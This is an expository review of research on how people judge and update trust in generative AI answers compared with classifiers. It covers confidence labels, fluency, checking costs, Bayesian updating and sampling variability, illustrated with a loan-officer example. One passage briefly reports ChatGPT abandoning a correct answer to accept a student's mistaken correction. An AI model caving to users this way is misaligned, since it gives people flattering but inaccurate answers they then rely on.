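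In one study, 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can be measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The figure was between 75% and 78% for the models' hidden confidence scores, and 59% or 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Participants also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the exam questions.

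Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Longer ones made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% with a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]", which the analysis treats as no difference. People believed answers much less when the text began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the trials in which the hedge matched the model's hidden score, people's confidence corresponded more closely to whether the answers were right.

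However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. They could now tell which answers were doubtful but did not know enough to correct them. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with a classifier four years earlier. This is the clearest case so far of a result that holds for both predictive models and generative AI.

Hedges are also only as reliable as the score they are based on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects later results in which models score 70% to 85%, by the same measure, at separating their own right and wrong answers on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce that to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

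Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested whether on-screen indicators could help people judge whether an answer was right. They showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and beneath or within it was a confidence label, a percentage, a confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with matching language, or no indicator. Some of the errors were not subtle. One answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass to get acceleration.

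On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers at 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence earned 3.77 and low confidence 3.62. Warren and colleagues had assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, so an arbitrary label moved people's ratings about as much as the truth did. Both effects are tiny. No format produced reliably different accuracy ratings from any other, or from no indicator at all. (Participants had nothing at stake and saw one answer each, so they may not have read it very closely.)

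Scores may work less well on text because people interpret them differently, as eight interviews by the same researchers suggest. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the response was right. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or how closely the response matched its source, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked. A classifier's score is less ambiguous because it applies to a single label. If the officer's chatbot attached "85%" to its four paragraphs, she couldn't tell whether the number applied to the savings figure, the advice about a guarantor or the final verdict.

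### Does fluent text hide errors?

A common explanation for this is that generated text reads well even when it is wrong. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) notes that readers often treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. Smooth prose was also a rough sign of care because it took effort to write, but generative AI has removed almost all of that effort. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluency and citations strongly shape how people evaluate language models' answers and can mask factual errors.

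AI-generated text can be tiring to read even when it is grammatical and confident. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports widespread anecdotal complaints that AI prose is hard to follow, and says researchers have hardly studied the question.

A direct test would put the same error into smooth and clumsy prose and count how many readers catch it in each version. None of the experiments described so far did this. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and hedging. Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues varied whether there was an explanation, which changes the content as well as the style.

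Zhu, Truong and colleagues (*Justified or Just Convincing?*, 2026) measured how well raters, mostly language models rather than people, could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's working. In one model family, they also measured the effect of preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the kinds of answers people like. When raters had missed an error in school arithmetic from the answer alone, reading the working helped them catch it 72% of the time before the model had preference training and 60% of the time afterwards. More accurate models also tended to make errors that were harder to spot.

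Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training polished the text and removed cues to the error, but the training may also have changed what the working said. Raters did no better when the researchers only restyled the explanations, but adding information from outside the explanation did help. This suggests that missing information is the larger problem. Their comparison with 19 students fits that reading. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the working and 80.9% with it, so the working made little difference.

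The evidence suggests that longer and more confident text makes people believe an answer more, without much improving their ability to tell whether it is right. Whether fluency itself hides errors from human readers, as is popularly claimed, is still an open question.

### The cost of checking and the pull of the prose

An error can slip through because the text was convincing or because checking it was too much trouble. A simple decision rule keeps the two apart. Checking is worth it when

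*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance, in the reader's opinion, that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on it, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose a bad loan would cost the bank $5,000, and a check would catch an error 80% of the time but take an hour of the officer's time, worth $50. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong, checking is worth $400 to her and she should do it. If persuasive prose lowers her estimate to 1%, checking seems worth only $40 and she will skip it. She will also skip it if her estimate stays at 10% but the check takes more than a working day. The bank sees the same unchecked error in both cases, but the first calls for correcting her estimate and the second for making the check faster.

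Text takes a lot of work to check because it contains many claims. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a finding that almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking, and concludes that nobody can realistically check everything. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 14 said they always verified responses and 39 said they never did.

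Kim and colleagues' experiment does not separate the two causes, the choice not to check and the effect of the text. Of their 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on a question, and when Theta was wrong they got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. People clicked slightly less when there was also an explanation, which would suggest that the explanation persuaded them, but that difference could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants could not verify, which largely removes the choice to check, so their results mainly reflect the effect of the text.

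*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the two. Participants checked details that a language model had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. The researchers had planted errors, so on average 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the detail was right.

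Both aids made checking faster. People with the retrieved paragraphs judged the details about as well as people with the whole article, but people with the explanation accepted more false details. This suggests that effort is not the only obstacle, since reducing it should not have made people less accurate. Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each detail, even the false ones, so a model asked for a neutral verdict might mislead people less. But the explanations sometimes included reasons why a detail was false, and people who received them still missed more errors.

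The effort needed to check an answer also matters. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about videos. They could all watch the videos, and most groups could also ask a chatbot about them. For some participants, the chatbot began to give false answers in the third and last round. Compared with people who had no chatbot, these participants' accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points where they had watched the relevant part of the video and by 29 to 32 points where they hadn't, but their confidence barely changed.

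People chose whether to watch the videos, so those who watched may have been more careful. But Møller and colleagues assigned video length at random. In the round with false answers, people skipped the relevant part for about 45% of questions when the videos lasted under a minute and about 60% when they lasted one to five minutes. Both groups used the same chatbot, so the extra skipping probably came from the time it took to check.

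## How beliefs change after right and wrong answers

So far the loan officer has had only the answers to judge by. Sometimes she also finds out whether an answer was right, as when a colleague notices that the chatbot misread a bank statement.

The best-known result about reliance on predictive models is that people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms them. To tell whether the same happens with generative AI, we need to know how strongly people react to its errors, how strongly they should react, and how often they find out about them.

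### Watching a predictive model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates. Before betting, some watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each one. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students.

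The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's in the MBA task, and 90% to 97% more in a task that involved ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own errors did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. Across the studies, the model outperformed 83% of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model perform also made people less likely to choose it when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

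The MBA model's forecasts were better than people's but still not good. They missed by about 23 percentiles on average and came within 5 percentiles of the truth less than one time in five. Dietvorst and colleagues had told participants that the model was sophisticated and that thoughtful analysts had built it, so anyone who believed this had good reason to think less of the model after seeing 15 forecasts. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen its forecasts. The mistake was to bet on the human forecasts, which were worse. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

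Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied what happens when people have also heard how accurate a model is supposed to be. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each prediction, they saw the model's answer and could change their own. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others got no figure, but everyone saw the same 40 model predictions. Halfway through, a screen showed each participant their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

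Before that screen appeared, people followed the model more if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before the screen, but only 1.4% after it. In a second experiment, whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% still affected how much people followed the model after they had seen it score 100%, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it score 55%. In a third experiment, the later predictions were the same for everyone, but the model's observed score in the first half varied. People followed the model more if that score was higher, whatever its stated accuracy.

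An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people trusted the model more after learning that it had outscored them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. This seems to conflict with the bets in the MBA study. The form of the feedback may explain some of the difference. People can easily see who did better when they get one comparison of scores for 20 cases, but from 15 separate misses they mainly learn that the model can be wrong. But the tasks also differed, since the MBA study used percentile forecasts, which are almost never exactly right, instead of yes-or-no predictions.

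### How far a belief should move

A loss of confidence is an overreaction only if it is larger than the evidence justifies, so researchers need a benchmark. For answers that are simply right or wrong, they often use the Beta–Bernoulli model. It treats the system's accuracy as an unknown fixed rate and treats a person's initial belief as though it came from a number of earlier answers. If the initial belief is *p* and carries the weight of *S* earlier answers, Bayes' rule gives

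posterior mean = (*S* × *p* + successes) / (*S* + trials)

Suppose the officer thinks a tool is right 70% of the time and gives that belief a weight of 10, as if she had already seen seven right answers and three wrong ones. One wrong answer makes it seven right out of 11, so her belief should fall to 63.6%. If she updates at half the prescribed rate, it falls to about 66.8%. The weight matters a great deal, as the same 70% belief shows with other values of *S*:

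| Weight of the initial belief | After one right answer | After one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 63.6% |
| 50 | 70.6% | 68.6% |

In every row, the wrong answer changes the belief more than the right one does. The prescribed change is proportional to the surprise, and an error is more surprising than a success when someone expects the tool to be right. So a person who reacts more strongly to errors than to successes is not necessarily judging the system unfairly.

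The formula also helps explain the speed-dating results. If one person has read that a model is 60% accurate and another has read that it is 90% accurate, and each gives that figure a weight of 10, then after both see it get 16 out of 20 right, they should believe it is 73.3% and 83.3% accurate, respectively. The gap between them shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10. In the experiment, the influence of stated accuracy similarly shrank without disappearing.

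However, a weight of 10 may be too low for a figure that comes from a large test. If the 90% came from 500 cases just like the officer's own, 16 right answers out of 20 should lower her estimate only to 89.6%. Lowering it further makes sense only if she suspects that her cases differ from those in the test. Yin and colleagues point out that this is often so in practice.

### How far beliefs do move

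Biswas and colleagues compared the beliefs of 240 participants with this benchmark. The simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. In total, participants made 7,200 reports of their beliefs after feedback.

Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe if the next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong, to work out how much weight each person gave to their initial belief. Someone who starts at 70% and says she would drop to 65% after an error gives her initial belief a weight of 13, because 0.7 × 13 / 14 is 0.65. The formula then gives the benchmark for her later beliefs.

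People's beliefs moved in the direction the benchmark prescribed, but only about half as far. The updating rate was 0.52 when the analysis included only people whose answers to the two questions made sense, and between 0.47 and 0.49 when Biswas and colleagues relaxed that rule or replaced missing weights with a standard one. Because the benchmark rests on people's own predictions, they changed their minds about half as much as they had said they would. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from exaggerated predictions rather than a reluctance to learn.

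Beliefs stayed away from the truth because people updated slowly, started out confident and had only a short task to learn from. Someone who began the grammar task expecting the assistant to be right 70% of the time, with a weight of 10 on that belief, and then saw three right answers out of ten should end at 50%. If she updated at half that rate, she would end at 60%. Both figures are far above the assistant's real accuracy of 30%, and most of the remaining error comes from the confident start and the short task.

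Each accuracy level was used in only one task, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to poor accuracy from a reaction to grammar questions. It also simplifies generative AI, since each scripted answer was either right or wrong and the correction was immediate, as in experiments with classifiers.

Beliefs affected reliance. A belief 10 points higher was associated with about 1.2 times the odds of delegating to the assistant, while higher self-confidence was associated with lower odds. This helps explain how people can update their beliefs slowly and still abandon algorithms after seeing them err, as earlier work found. Suppose the officer thinks the tool is right 70% of the time and that she is right 68% of the time. If she updates at half the Bayesian rate, one error lowers her estimate of the tool to 66.8%. That is just below her estimate of herself, so she switches to her own judgement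 even though her belief has barely changed. In the MBA study, where people had to bet everything on one forecaster, small changes in belief could have had similarly large effects.

### Reports that do not move

An average rate of one half could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that some reports move all the way and others don't move at all. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* to distinguish between these possibilities.

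Participants reported exactly the same belief before and after feedback in 67.3% of trials. In 76.4% of trials, their reports changed by less than five points or not at all. Among the reports that changed, the updating rate was 0.949 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08), which is compatible with a rate of 1.

Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people follow Bayes' rule almost exactly whenever they update, because the calculation includes only reports that changed. The loan officer, for example, starts at 70% with a weight of 10, sees two errors in a row, and updates at half the Bayesian rate. Her belief falls to 66.8% and then to 64.2%. But she rounds her reports to the nearest ten, so she says 70% after the first error and 60% after the second. Her only visible change is 10 points, on a trial where Bayes' rule called for 5.3. Someone who looked only at the reports that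 changed would estimate her updating rate at 1.9 times the Bayesian rate, nearly four times its true value.

We also don't know why participants left their reports unchanged. A participant may have ignored the feedback, changed her mind by too little to be worth reporting, or grown tired of moving a slider. Accurate starting beliefs don't fully explain the unchanged reports, though. Participants who never changed a report in all 30 trials saw feedback that was about as surprising as everyone else's, yet their final beliefs were an average of 29.5 points away from the assistant's accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for people who changed a report at least once.

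The reanalysis also shows a slight sign that people are especially sensitive to errors. People were more likely to change their reported beliefs when the feedback was surprising, as the Beta–Bernoulli model predicts. After accounting for surprise, they were still slightly less likely to change them after a right answer than after a wrong one. Biswas and colleagues note that coarse reporting could produce the same pattern, as could the fact that beliefs near 100% have little room to rise.

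The data don't yet show which description is correct, but the answer matters a lot to designers. If people adjust their beliefs after every error, but only half as much as they should, showing them more errors will eventually make their beliefs accurate. If most errors don't change their beliefs at all, a running total of the tool's right and wrong answers might work better than showing them another error.

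### The same record from another source

Each study so far used one kind of system. To find out whether people treat errors by generative AI differently, researchers have to keep the errors the same and change the source.

In January 2024, Australian researchers asked 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Each question came with an answer from an "AI-assistant". Half the participants saw answers written by ChatGPT, and the rest saw featured snippets, which are extracts that Google's AI selects from web pages. Participants could accept the answer, reject it or decline to respond, and they gained five cents if they were right and lost five cents if they were wrong. The assistant's first answer was always right, its second was right for only some participants, and its third was always wrong. Participants learned the truth after each question.

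People relied on ChatGPT's text and the snippets to about the same extent on all three questions. By the third question, trust averaged 4.20 on a seven-point scale among people who had seen an error on the second question and 4.66 among those who hadn't. The researchers detected no difference between the two sources in the size of this gap.

This is weak evidence that the two are equal. With about 50 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the difference between the two drops is roughly three quarters of a point, which is larger than the average drop. Participants did not know which AI had supplied the answers, so ChatGPT's reputation could not affect them. A snippet is a paragraph that a person wrote and an algorithm chose, so the comparison is between two kinds of text and doesn't include anything like a classifier's label.

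Some of the reported statistics are also inconsistent. The researchers say that trust in ChatGPT's text fell faster than trust in the snippets between the first and second questions, and they report *F* = 1.01 with *p* below 0.001. An *F* that small would normally give a *p* of about 0.39, which is no evidence of a difference. For the test of whether an error hurt trust in one source more than the other, they report *F* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.77, but that *F* gives a *p* of about 0.34. An *F* of 0.09 would match the reported *p*, so a zero may be missing. The error test is non-significant either way, but the claim about the faster fall is unreliable until someone checks it against the data.

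In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, a discussion paper from Helsinki, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people online and showed them all the same 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. One group read that the sequences were an AI model's predictions of stock prices, another that they were a human forecaster's, and a third that they came from rolls of a die. After each sequence, participants decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The analysis covers 810 people, because the researchers had planned to leave out the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%.

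A good record made people more willing to count on success next time, by about the same amount for the AI and the human. The share who counted on success was higher after mostly successful sequences than after mostly unsuccessful ones, by 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human, and only 30 for dice. Even for dice, the difference should have been above zero, because the threshold for success was unknown and could vary between sequences. After a recent run of successes, people also expected the dice to fail next, but they showed little of this with the AI or the human.

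Herold and colleagues conclude that people see AI as "quasi-human" because participants reacted to its record more than to the dice's and less than to the person's. The evidence for the difference between the AI and the dice is solid, but the evidence for the difference between the AI and the person is weaker. A simple test using one average per participant found no significant difference. A regression on all 19,440 decisions did find one, but it accounted only for differences in participants' general optimism, not in how strongly they reacted to success. Leaving out the latter tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

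The AI's record did not produce a larger reaction than the human's, as it should have if people held errors against AI more than against humans. After mostly unsuccessful sequences, participants were if anything slightly more willing to rely on the AI than on the person. However, they weren't choosing between the two, and unlike in most of the older studies, their own forecasts were not at stake. The AI predictions came from ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, but participants saw only a row of successes and failures, with no text.

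*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports a different result from a live comparison of a language model with human advisers. People followed the model's advice 83% of the time and another participant's 65% of the time, and a helpful track record benefited the model more than the human. The human advisers had to argue in their own words and may have argued less well, which could explain the difference from the Helsinki study, where there were no arguments to compare.

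None of these experiments compared a classifier and a chatbot with the same record on the same task. Still, when people learn quickly and clearly whether an answer was right, they trust generative AI less after errors and more after successes, much as they do other advisers. That part of the research on predictive models probably applies to generative AI too. There is less reason to assume that the special harshness towards algorithms also carries over, since the experiments with language models have not reproduced it. None of these studies measured an updating rate for a classifier, so we can't yet tell from the figure of one half whether people learn more slowly about chatbots than about classifiers.

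### When feedback is late, partial or absent

Most chatbot answers come without feedback on whether they are correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* is the most useful source on what difference this feedback makes, because it reports nearly the same experiment with and without it.

In the version with feedback, 123 students discussed five two-choice questions about science and reasoning with an adviser. The adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, though the instructions didn't say so, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student, and students learned the truth after each conversation. For the last question, the researchers picked one the student felt unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's original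 answer.

Students came round to the adviser's view on the last question 95% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier ones, 80% if it had been right on two, and 61% if it had been wrong on all four. The last figure is less gullible than it looks, because under the Beta–Bernoulli model someone who began at 70% with a weight of 10 would still give the adviser a 50% chance of being right after four straight errors. The students had also noticed the adviser's record. When asked to rate how often it was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave 5.6 to the adviser that had always been wrong and 3.0 to the one that had never been wrong. But they did not pick up on the quality of its argument on the last question, since they were no more likely to accept its answer when it was true than when it was false.

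Another 128 students had the same conversations without learning the right answers. They found an adviser that had always been right no more persuasive than one that had always been wrong. Across the four experiments in the series, people who learned the right answers followed consistently right advisers 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Those who didn't learn the answers followed them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

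In terms of the formula, there are no successes or failures to count when feedback is absent, so the officer's belief should stay where it started. In practice she will probably keep a rough count of her own and score an answer as right if it looked right. If *a* is the system's accuracy, *h* the share of right answers that she accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that she accepts, the accuracy she sees will be

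apparent accuracy = *a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

At the acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues found for full reasoning traces, a system that was always right would seem 75% accurate to the officer, and one that was always wrong would seem 54% accurate. At the rates that Kim and colleagues found for answers with explanations, the system that was always right would seem 78% accurate and the one that was always wrong would seem 83% accurate. More experience would not correct these estimates, because each new answer would only make the officer more certain of them.

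A reviewer can also keep a rough count of a classifier's right and wrong answers by checking whether its labels match her own view of each application. If she is right 65% of the time on yes-or-no cases, she will agree with a perfect classifier 65% of the time and with one that is always wrong 35% of the time. Her count is a poor guide to accuracy, as it is with a chatbot. But if she decides before seeing the label, her judgment is independent of the classifier, whereas she judges a chatbot's answer after reading the chatbot's argument for it.

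People notice some errors in everyday use. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible statements from a language model. About two thirds of those who used language models said they had encountered one, and 14% weren't sure. When asked how this affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a significant loss.

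Most respondents already knew that chatbots hallucinate, and an error that someone expects should change her belief very little, so the 49% does not prove that people ignore errors. Some of the significant losses of trust seem to have happened during the survey itself, when Ryser and colleagues showed an example to people who had not known about the problem. One of them wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." That respondent had been using ChatGPT to summarise texts and presumably could not tell which summaries were wrong.

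Feedback on a text can also be partial. Suppose the officer later learns that three of the chatbot's four paragraphs were sound and the advice about a guarantor was wrong. If she scores the whole answer as a failure, her belief should fall from 70% to 63.6%. If she scores it as a success because the overall verdict held up, her belief should rise to 72.7%. If she gives it three quarters of a point, her belief should barely rise, to 70.5%. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which score she should use. This problem doesn't arise with a label that is either right or wrong.

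Some evidence suggests that errors affect people's beliefs about a system less when it is debatable whether they are errors. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who corrected a system that detects objects in images came to trust it less and consider it less accurate. People who corrected a system that classifies text, where the right category was more debatable, did not. The researchers suspect that correcting plain mistakes makes them more memorable. This is still a hypothesis, since images and text differ in other ways. But both systems were predictive models, so people's reactions to errors may depend on whether the answers are clear or debatable, and only partly on whether the AI is predictive or generative. People often give generative AI tasks with debatable answers, so its errors would then often affect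 their beliefs less.

Late feedback is a problem for both of the officer's tools. By the time a loan goes bad, the bank may have retrained the classifier and the chatbot's developer may have replaced the model behind it, so the outcome is evidence about a system she no longer uses. A tool can also look better than it is because she never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose the classifier approves 80 of 100 applicants and 72 of them repay, while 10 of the 20 it rejects would have repaid. If she follows it every time, she will see it get 72 out of 80 right, or 90%. Its accuracy across all 100 applicants is 82%, because only 10 of the 20 rejections were correct.

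The bank can partly address this for the classifier by storing every label, approving a few rejected applicants as a test, and showing the officer a running score, like the scoreboard in the speed-dating experiment. To do the same for the chatbot, the bank would have to decide which claims in the chatbot's four paragraphs to score, and someone would have to check them.

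## When the same question gets different answers

The chatbot is even harder to score when it answers the same question in different ways, such as rating the same application a "moderate concern" one day and a serious one the next. Whether the loan officer should then trust it less depends on how she uses its answers. If she asks each question only once, the variation gives her no reason to rely on it differently, even though trusting it less seems natural.

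### Why generated answers vary

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next fragment of text a score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of fragment *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model favours high-scoring fragments. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the next word is "moderate" with probability 60% and "serious" with probability 40%. The split becomes 69% to 31% at *T* = 0.5, and 55% to 45% at *T* = 2. At *T* = 0 the model always picks the most probable word, so its output should be deterministic, "at least theoretically", as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) puts it.

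Hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that providers process requests from many users in batches and split the work across processor cores. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different batch can shift the scores slightly and change which option ranks first when two are nearly tied. The paper cites tests from 2024 and 2025 in which accuracy on the same questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the shifts in the model's probabilities, which were negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for the less certain ones, between 0.2 and 0.8.

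The officer causes some of the variation by how she words the question. "Is this applicant safe?" and "What could go wrong with this applicant?" can lead to different assessments. Earlier messages are also part of the request. In several of the student conversations in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), ChatGPT apologised and accepted the student's correction, and in one it gave "b) Mac" as the correct answer after an earlier response had contradicted it.

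Finally, the developer may change the model. OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. Updates change classifiers too, as Bansal and colleagues showed with their two credit-risk models, so sampling, rather than updates, distinguishes the officer's two tools.

### How much answers vary now

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model was right on four tries at each of its four questions.

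The stricter score requires 16 right answers in a row, on four different questions, so a model fails the family if it always gets even one of those questions wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. The drop therefore does not mean that the models changed their answers 14% of the time.

The results for a single question asked four times are closer to the officer's situation. The top five models were right all four times on 94% to 98% of questions, only slightly less often than they were right on a single try. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, about 9% to 16% of questions would have received both right and wrong answers over four tries. The actual figure was 0.4% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and no more than 3.2% for the other four. So when these models make a mistake, they usually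 make it every time. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave both right and wrong answers on 31% of questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so everyday questions should cause fewer errors. But the officer's four paragraphs can vary in many more ways than the short answers to those questions, which are either right or wrong.

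In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) sorted these differences into types. They collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers in 2023 by repeating a question, rewording it, or asking whether the first answer was correct. In some pairs, the main answer changed. In others, it stayed the same, but one response gave different supporting details, more of them, or a longer account of the same ones. Most often, only the wording differed. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters only where it changes something the process depends on. For the officer, a change from "moderate" to "serious" probably matters and a synonym doesn't, but it is harder to say whether the missing guarantor does.

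Software is not very good at judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, generated ten answers to each of 100 requests with three small open models and had 2,976 people rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. Four common automatic measures correlated with these ratings at 0.71 to 0.75 overall, and mostly did worse on real chatbot requests than on simple questions about a story. Consistency is harder to measure for prose than for yes-or-no answers, where it is a simple percentage, because someone has to decide which prose answers count as the same.

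### Asking once and asking twice

An invented example shows when variation should matter to the officer. She has 100 applications, each with a yes-or-no question, and two systems that can answer it. The classifier is always right on 80 applications and always wrong on the other 20. The generator is right with probability 0.8 on every application, independently each time she asks.

Suppose she repeatedly picks an application at random, asks one system about it, learns whether the answer was right, and puts the application back in the pile. Either system has an 80% chance of being right each time, so the record of right and wrong answers has the same probability distribution for both. Under the Beta–Bernoulli model, she should therefore hold the same beliefs about both, and she could not tell from any amount of this feedback which system she was using.

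If she asks about each application twice, the two systems come apart. The classifier always repeats itself, so its second answer tells her nothing and she should still give it an 80% chance of being right. The generator's two answers are both right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they disagree the remaining 32% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

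0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

When the two answers disagree, one of them must be right, but she can't tell which, so each has a 50% chance. Averaged over the cases where the answers agree and those where they disagree, the generator is still right 80% of the time. The second answer only separates the applications she can be fairly sure about from those she should check.

These figures depend on the assumption that every application is equally hard for the generator. Real systems find some questions easier than others, which places them somewhere between the two in the example. Let *a* be the system's accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between its first answer being right and its second answer being right. Then

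chance of disagreement = 2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *ρ*)

accuracy when the answers agree = [*a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)] / [1 − 2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *ρ*)]

For a system that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation *ρ* | Answers disagree | Right when answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the generator) | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 81% |
| 1 (the classifier) | 0% | 80% |

The leading models that Kelly and colleagues tested belong near the bottom of such a table because their errors mostly recur. Although generative, they behave much like the classifier on short questions with a right answer. Getting the same answer twice from one of them should make the officer only slightly more confident than getting it once.

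The number of possible answers also matters, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while two wrong answers to an open question may well differ. If the generator's errors were spread evenly over four wrong answers, two matching answers would be right 98.5% of the time. That figure is probably too high for most questions, since errors tend to concentrate on one plausible wrong answer.

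The calculation also assumes that the two answers are independent, so the officer would have to ask in two separate conversations, because in a single conversation the first answer is part of the input to the second. She would also have to choose at random which applications to ask about twice. In practice she will ask again when something looks odd, and the generator may be less accurate on odd cases. If it is right on only 60% of them, two matching answers are right 69% of the time instead of 94%.

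Asking twice also lets us estimate a minimum error rate without waiting for loans to mature. When two yes-or-no answers to the same question conflict, exactly one is wrong, so the system's error rate must be at least half its disagreement rate. If the generator's answers conflict on 32% of applications, at least 16% of its answers are wrong (the true figure here is 20%). But a low disagreement rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can be highly consistent while confidently wrong, as the classifier is on its 20 bad cases.

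So variation in a chatbot's answers should not by itself change how accurate the officer thinks it is, or how far she follows a single answer. The variation matters when she repeats a request, compares her answer with one a colleague received, or tries to work out which kinds of application the system gets wrong.

### Learning where the errors fall

That last kind of knowledge can improve decisions a lot. Suppose the officer's own judgement is right 65% of the time on any application. If she learns which 20 applications the classifier gets wrong and decides those herself, she can expect 80 + 13 = 93 right decisions out of 100. The generator doesn't get the same 20 applications wrong each time, so she can't learn which ones to override. If she overrides it on any 20, she can expect only 64 + 13 = 77 right decisions, compared with 80 if she follows it every time.

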